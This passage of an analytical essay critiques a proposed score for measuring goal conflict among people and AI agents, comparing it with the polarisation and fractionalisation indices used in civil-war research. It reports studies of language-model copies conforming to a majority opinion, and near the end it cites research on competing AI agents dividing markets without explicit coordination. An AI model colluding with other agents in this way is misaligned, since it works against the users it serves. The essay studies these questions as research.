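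Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that problem areas are hard to define. They note that obeying a stop sign combines following the law, reducing the risk of collision and behaving predictably, and that a driver can do one of these without another. A driver who rolls slowly through the sign, for example, breaks the law but remains predictable. They also propose splitting an area when one person has conflicting goals within it. Someone torn over a cookie, for instance, has one goal about consuming sugar and another about enjoying the cookie. They do not test this proposal, and each split would add another area to the average.

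Reporting a separate score for each area avoids most of this problem. The paper does so for the shopping case, where the area scores of 0.09 and 0.42 are much more informative than the overall score of 0.26. For the vehicle case, it plots only the overall score.

### Tests on real data

In a 2023 workshop paper, Kierans and colleagues left more thorough verification of the model for later. In the 2025 paper, they say that their simulations "validate key properties" of it. The simulations confirm that the code and the algebra agree, but they could not test whether the score tracks real conflict, because they used no data from real conflicts.

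CARLA's penalties, a scoring rule for a driving competition, are the only numbers in either case that come from an outside source. By contrast, the 2017 work on contention used opinion polls and election results. There seems to be no published use of the misalignment score on real data, although the authors have linked to their code.

Kierans and colleagues suggest where to test the score next. Candidates include Melting Pot, a set of multiplayer environments for AI agents that learn by trial and error, and Google DeepMind's Concordia, which uses language models to simulate people interacting. Either could supply an outcome to compare with the score, which the existing cases lack. If populations with higher scores cooperated less or did worse overall, the score would have predicted something that the researchers had not put in by hand.

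Researchers would still need to find out what goals the agents hold. This is relatively easy in Melting Pot, because the designers set the rewards, but much harder with language models. In an article for The Conversation, Kierans writes that their "black box nature" makes it hard to learn the goals of the agents they power, and suggests that research into models' inner workings might help. The 2024 preprint proposes the less direct method of collecting data on people's preferences and measuring how often a model's answers satisfy particular objectives. That would replace some assumed numbers with measured ones, but researchers would still have to decide how far one goal conflicts with another.

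## What the score does not register

Some problems with the score would remain even if researchers could measure every goal and weight. Kierans and colleagues treat conflict as symmetric, give every agent the same chance of selection, ignore power and take goals as fixed. They list these simplifications in their appendix. Other problems, which they do not discuss, follow from the formulas. The recalculated scores below are not from their papers.

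### One system and many people

A population can appear better aligned when an AI system works against more people. Suppose one system conflicts completely with n − 1 people who agree among themselves, and all weights are 1. Then n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs conflict, so the score is 2/n. The score is 1 with one person, 0.2 with nine people, and 0.02 with 99 people.

In the shopping case, replacing one customer with 100 identical ones also lowers the household score, from 0.42 to about 0.02, even though each customer's conflict with the recommender is as bad as before. The score drops because 4,950 of the 5,151 pairs now consist of two customers who want the same thing.

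The result also depends on how the analyst counts software. A footnote in the paper says that it is easy to add more agents of any kind and recalculate. If each of the 100 customers has a separate copy of the recommender, and each copy counts as an agent, the household score is 0.35. The paper has no rule for deciding whether one program with 100 users is one agent or 100.

The simplest remedy is to report each type of pair separately. The average for customers paired with the recommender is 0.70, however many customers there are. But reporting only the human-AI pairs would hide the disagreements among people that the authors set out to measure.

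Another remedy is to change the sampling or artificially scale up part of the population. Kierans and colleagues say future work could do this, but they advise against it because they want the model to help align AI more fairly. Counting the one AI system 99 times, to match the 99 people, would raise the score from 0.02 to 0.50.

Their worry about fairness is a good reason not to scale up some of the people. Suppose the people hold mutually exclusive goals and a developer gives an AI system whichever goal makes the score lowest. With equal sampling, that is the largest group's goal. If the members of a smaller group counted double, their goal might give the lowest score instead. If only the AI system is scaled up, the largest group's goal still gives the lowest score.

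### Indifference

In the vehicle case, the area "hitting a pedestrian" scores 0.70 when the car's weight is 0.50 and the pedestrian's is 0.99. If the car's weight were 0.10, the area would score 0.31. If it were 0, the area would score 0, and the average over all eight areas would fall from 0.21 to 0.12. A car that gives no weight to hitting people therefore appears better aligned with a pedestrian than a car that tries to avoid hitting them.

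The formula treats an agent with zero weight as having no goal, and so as conflicting with nothing. This makes sense for a bystander, such as a villager with no opinion about Saturday's dance. But a moving car with no goal concerning pedestrians may still endanger them because of its other goals, such as keeping up its speed. The formula compares goals only within the same problem area, so it never compares the car's goal for speed with the pedestrian's goal of not being hit.

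The best reply is that the model permits conflict values between the null goal and other goals. The authors suggest using them for persuasion, where one agent wants to give goals to others who have none, though they left this out of their experiments. An analyst could likewise assign a conflict value of 1 between having no goal about collisions and wanting to avoid them.

That change has no effect by itself, because the geometric mean of 0 and 0.99 is still 0. The analyst would also have to replace the geometric mean, for instance with the ordinary average the authors used in 2024, which would give 0.495. The authors preferred the geometric mean partly because it lowers the scores of such one-sided conflicts, but here that hides the problem.

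### Power and direction

The authors concede that the model ignores hierarchy and power. If the car and the pedestrian swapped weights, the score for a collision would still be 0.70, even though the car can kill the pedestrian and the pedestrian can do little to the car. One dissenter among ten agents produces a score of 0.2 whether the dissenter is a child or the company that runs the local power grid.

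The direction of a conflict would be fairly easy to add, since the formula already sums over ordered pairs. If someone's drumming keeps a neighbour awake at night, but the neighbour's sleep does not stop the drumming, an analyst could record a conflict value of 1 in one direction and 0 in the other. The average of 0.5 would hide the direction again, so the analyst would also need to report how much conflict each agent causes and suffers.

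Power is harder to include. One could multiply each directed conflict value by the harm that one agent can do to the other, but this requires estimating what each agent can do. Reporting potential harm as a separate factor, as the 2017 model of controversy did with importance, would be clearer, because readers could tell whether a high figure came from widespread disagreement or from a few dangerous conflicts. Sampling powerful agents more often would be worse, because a developer who wanted a low score would have a reason to favour those agents' goals.

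### Two large camps or many small ones

With mutually exclusive goals and full weights, a large population split evenly into two groups scores 0.5, and one split evenly into ten scores 0.9. The second population is not obviously worse off, since ten small groups may find it hard to organise against each other, while two large ones can fight.

Economists have studied this question in relation to civil war. For ethnic and religious groups they use the Gini–Simpson index, which matches the misalignment score in this simple case, under the name *fractionalisation*. In 1994 Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed a measure of *polarisation* instead. In their model, the antagonism that one person feels towards another depends on the distance between their groups and on how strongly the person identifies with their own group, which increases with the group's size. Adding up everyone's antagonism gives:

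polarisation = K × [sum over all ordered pairs of groups of π_i^(1 + α) × π_j × d_ij]

Here π_i is group i's share of the population, d_ij is the distance between groups i and j, K is a scaling constant, and α, which is above 0 and at most about 1.6, sets how much identification matters. If α were 0, K were 1 and conflict values replaced distances, the formula would give the misalignment score for a large population with full weights.

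One of Esteban and Ray's axioms shows the effect of α. Suppose a population has one large group and two small groups that are close to each other and far from the large one. Under the axiom, polarisation should rise if the two small groups merge. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, prove that an index of this kind satisfies the axiom only if identification matters, so the misalignment score violates it. For example, suppose half of a large population holds one goal, and two quarters hold goals that conflict completely with it but only slightly (0.2) with each other. The score is 0.525. If the two quarters adopt a compromise goal that still conflicts completely with the first, the score falls to 0.5, although the population is now split into two equal, opposed groups.

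The distance between ethnic groups is hard to measure, so Marta Reynal-Querol simplified the index by recording only whether two people belong to the same group. With α = 1 and K = 4, the Reynal-Querol index is 4 times the sum of π_i² × (1 − π_i), and its maximum is 1, when there are two equal groups. In *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol give Guatemala as an example of high polarisation without especially high fractionalisation. Its population is 55% Ladino, 42% Maya and 3% other groups.

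| Population | Misalignment score or fractionalisation | Reynal-Querol index |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Guatemala's ethnic groups | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Three equal groups | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Five equal groups | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Ten equal groups | 0.90 | 0.36 |

In 2005 Montalvo and Reynal-Querol compared the two indices as predictors of civil war in 138 countries between 1960 and 1999, controlling for income, population, terrain, exports and democracy. Ethnic polarisation was a significant predictor. Fractionalisation fell just short of significance when they tested it alone, and its estimated effect almost disappeared when they added polarisation. By their estimate, raising a country's polarisation from the average of 0.51 to Guinea's 0.84 nearly doubles the probability of civil war.

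This seems to count against the misalignment score, but later work is kinder to it. Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, argue that the right index depends on what the groups are fighting over. A *public* prize, such as political power or an official religion, is worth as much to each member of the winning group however large the group is. A *private* prize, such as oil money or loot, has to be divided among the winners. In their model, the intensity of conflict is roughly proportional to:

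λ × polarisation + (1 − λ) × fractionalisation

where λ is the public share of what is at stake. With data on 138 countries from 1960 to 2008, they found that both indices predicted conflict, though the evidence for fractionalisation was weaker. Moving from the median country to the 90th percentile raised the predicted probability of conflict from about 16% to 27% for polarisation, and from about 19% to 25% for fractionalisation.

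If the results about civil wars carry over to populations that include AI, the score would suit competition for private prizes, such as a limited number of delivery slots that many shopping agents want. A polarisation index would suit disputes over a rule that binds everyone, such as what a widely used assistant may say about politics. The results may not carry over, but an analyst who knows the sizes of the goal groups can calculate both indices without further data.

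However, there is no single correct polarisation index to add. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol show that Esteban and Ray's axioms permit more indices than the original theorem implied, once we drop its assumption that people are infinitely divisible. They also show that researchers can drop an axiom that doesn't fit their case and keep the others. For instance, if antagonism stops growing beyond a certain distance, researchers can still use an index that satisfies the axiom about merging groups.

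### Goals that change

The score describes agents' goals at one moment. Language models can change their stated positions in response to other agents, and De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied how this affects whole groups. They typically used 50 copies of one model, each supporting one of two opinions. At each step they picked a copy at random, showed it the others' opinions and asked it to choose one of the two. The copies had no memory of earlier steps.

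With Google's Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently converged on self-identification. When 45 of the 50 copies started with "biological sex classification", almost every group converged on that instead. De Marzo and colleagues call this *collective misalignment*, meaning a group settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. This differs from the sense of misalignment used so far because it doesn't refer to the goals of anyone outside the group. Some of their opinion pairs, such as cats versus dogs, have little to do with human values.

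A simple formula fitted almost all of their data:

chance of choosing the first opinion = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The first opinion's lead, m, also runs from −1 to 1, h is the model's own bias towards the first opinion, and β is the strength of the majority's pull. A model with β = 2 and h = 0.2 chooses the first opinion 69% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 4% of the time if everyone else holds the other opinion. A group can stay stuck on the opinion the model is biased against if β is above 1 and the bias is small enough. For β = 2, the bias must be below about 0.27.

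Across nine models and 100 opinion pairs, this condition held for more than 60% of pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with a small ChatGPT model. The exceptions included Gemma groups, which always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", and Llama 3.1 8B groups, which always returned to "gender self-identification". The models were small or dated from 2025 or earlier, and they received only a list of labels with no arguments, so the percentages may not apply to newer models in realistic settings.

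In another experiment, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 Gemma copies and later removed them. On the gender question, the group stayed with the stubborn agents' opinion after they had gone. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

If the population contains only the 50 copies, the misalignment score is 0 once they all hold the same opinion, whichever opinion that is. If the analyst adds 50 people who share the models' original preference, the score rises from 0 to 0.51 when the copies switch to the opposing one. This supports the reply in Kierans and colleagues' appendix that analysts can track change by measuring the score repeatedly.

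Repeated measurement works only if the analyst observes the models' goals within the group. If the analyst questioned each copy alone, the copy would probably give its original opinion, and the score would be 0 before and after the switch. The analyst also can't use the score to predict a switch, because it is 0 both for a group that a few stubborn agents could tip and for one that hundreds could not tip. De Marzo and colleagues could predict the tipping points from β and h, which the score does not include.

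In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that alignment is a social process, in which agents influence each other's goals as they interact. They distinguish alignment with other agents' objectives, with broad human values, and with particular users' preferences. In their main example, AI agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company must deliver medical aid after an earthquake. All four want to deliver it effectively, but the charity wants to help the neediest first, each government prefers to help its own citizens, and the company wants to keep costs down.

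These four agents score 0 on whether to deliver aid. They score 1 on who should get it first if their four goals exclude each other. If three of them then give in to the most powerful government, the score drops to 0, as it would after a fair compromise. Carichon and colleagues worry about this kind of conformity and expect it to become more common as developers train agents to collaborate. Their position paper relies mainly on research about human groups, but the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues support the part about conformity.

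### Goals are not outcomes

Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not measure whether an agent's actions turn out well or badly for that agent. It also leaves out cooperation, so two agents who help each other get the same conflict value, 0, as two who ignore each other.

People can sometimes get good results from AI systems whose goals conflict with their own. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI models, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each model prefers better treatments but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every drug has one manufacturer and all the manufacturers take part, these biases cancel out in the average of the models' preferences, which ranks treatments as the doctor would.

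This is a case of a more general condition, that some weighted combination of the models' preferences comes close to the user's. Collina and colleagues prove that, under this condition, competition can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned model would. In one version of their result, the user tests all the models and then deals only with the best one. The proofs concern equilibrium, where no company can gain by changing only its own model. They also found some evidence that the condition is realistic. In opinion-poll data, a combination of several models' answers matched people's views better than any single model's did across a wide range of questions.

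The misalignment score can move in the wrong direction here. Suppose the conflict value is 0.3 between the doctor and each model and 0.6 between any two models, and all weights are 1. The score is 0.3 with one model and rises to 0.5 with five, although competition may now be protecting the doctor. If the five companies colluded and gave their models one shared goal, with the same conflict of 0.3 with the doctor, the score would fall to 0.1 even though the doctor would lose that protection. Collusion is a realistic concern, since Carichon and colleagues cite research in which competing AI agents divided up markets without explicit coordination.
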